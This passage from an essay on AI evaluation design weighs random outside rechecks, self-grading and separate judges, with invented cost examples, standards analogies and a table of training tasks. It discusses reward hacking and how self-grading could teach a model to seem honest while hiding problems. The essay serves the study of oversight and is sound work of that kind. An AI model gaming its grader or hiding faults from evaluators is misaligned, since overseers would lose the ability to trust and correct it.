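In another invented example, a company runs 1,000 evaluations a year. An internal check costs $2,000 and an outside one costs $40,000. The internal team gains $50,000 by passing a bad case but loses $2 million if exposed, and the outsider recognises half of the bad cases it rechecks. To remove the team's incentive to pass bad cases, the outsider has to recheck more than 5 percent of all cases, chosen at random. Internal checks alone would cost $2 million a year but leave the team a reason to be lenient. Outside checks of every case would cost $40 million. Internal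 checks with 6 percent of cases rechecked would remove the incentive for $4.4 million.

This arrangement works only if the penalty for being caught is large enough. If exposure cost the team only $100,000, even rechecking every case would not make honesty the better choice. The outsider must also choose the cases, since a company that knew which ones to expect could prepare them. And the outsider must be able to recognise a bad case, which is less likely if it uses the same judge model as the company.

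Random rechecks are much better at discouraging leniency than at catching honest mistakes. In the example, the outsider would find only 3 percent of the bad cases that the internal team had overlooked. That is acceptable when there are many cases and each one matters little, because the sample still shows how common the mistakes are. Random rechecks are inadequate when a single mistake could be disastrous, such as a decision to release a dangerous model, because they might leave that decision unchecked.

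Internal checks are enough when a missed fault would do little harm. A combination of internal and outside checks works best for large numbers of similar cases with moderate stakes. For a few decisions with very high stakes, an outside evaluator should examine every one, preferably using the internal team's records to save time. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents rated a mixture of independent verifiers and other mechanisms at least as highly as verifiers alone for catching real harms. This result fits the reasoning above, though the survey measured opinions.

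### Which training tasks need a separate evaluator

AI training involves an enormous number of small judgements and a few that matter much more. The grade for one practice answer hardly affects the finished model, but the decision about whether that model is safe to use can affect everyone who comes into contact with it.

One IEEE rule seems to count against any self-grading by a dangerous model. The rule requires tools that insert or translate code, such as some compilers, to have the same integrity level as the software they affect. An evaluator that supplies the reward shapes the model's weights in a similar way, so by analogy a high-risk model would need a high-integrity evaluator for every score.

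But IEEE also lets evaluators recommend safeguards that reduce a system's integrity level. For self-grading, saved checkpoints, sealed tests and ground truth on some of the problems could lower that level. The model could then keep supplying some of its own rewards, as long as a separate check is likely to catch the resulting errors before they do harm.

The table applies these arguments to the main evaluation tasks in training. The experiments on self-grading mostly used arithmetic and other simple tasks, so the lower rows are based more on reasoning than on measurement.

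| Task | Can the model do it for itself? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among drafts that a program will then test | Yes | The program catches many of the mistakes |
| Scoring practice problems with known answers | Yes, with ground truth on some problems and random outside regrading | There are many small errors, and a sample can reveal them |
| Scoring essays and other open-ended work | For low-stakes uses, with a separate monitor | Persuasive but poor answers can earn high scores |
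| Scoring honesty or acceptance of human oversight | No, a separate judge should do it | An error may teach the model to hide the problem |
| Watching the training for reward hacking | No, a separate judge should do it | The model is likely to miss the tricks that fooled it as a grader |
| Testing for dangerous abilities or goals before use | No, an outside organisation should take part | A single wrong decision could be disastrous |

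The case for a separate evaluator is strongest when a grading error would also make itself harder to detect. If a self-grading model marks its arithmetic too generously, anyone with an answer key can find out. But if it rewards answers that only appear honest, training may produce a model that also appears honest in later tests. This error is both more harmful and harder to catch, and later checks may not fully make up for it.

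For these tasks, a separate judge is also fairly cheap, and Rentschler and Roberts's results with a frozen copy suggest that developers would lose little accuracy by using one. Suppose running a separate judge for all safety-related scores added $2 million to the cost of training the model in the first example. The judge would pay for itself if it raised the chance of catching a serious fault by one percentage point. A frozen copy of the same model might not raise it that much, because it starts with the same blind spots. A judge from another developer, checked against known examples of dishonest answers, is more likely to do so.

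An outside organisation is much more expensive, so it makes sense to use one only for auditing samples of the scores and for the decisions in the last row. Yokogawa notes that the IEC standards require at least one independent assessment "before the hazards are introduced", meaning before a plant starts up. For a frontier model, that point comes when the company first lets the model act on the company's internal systems, which may be months before the public can use it.
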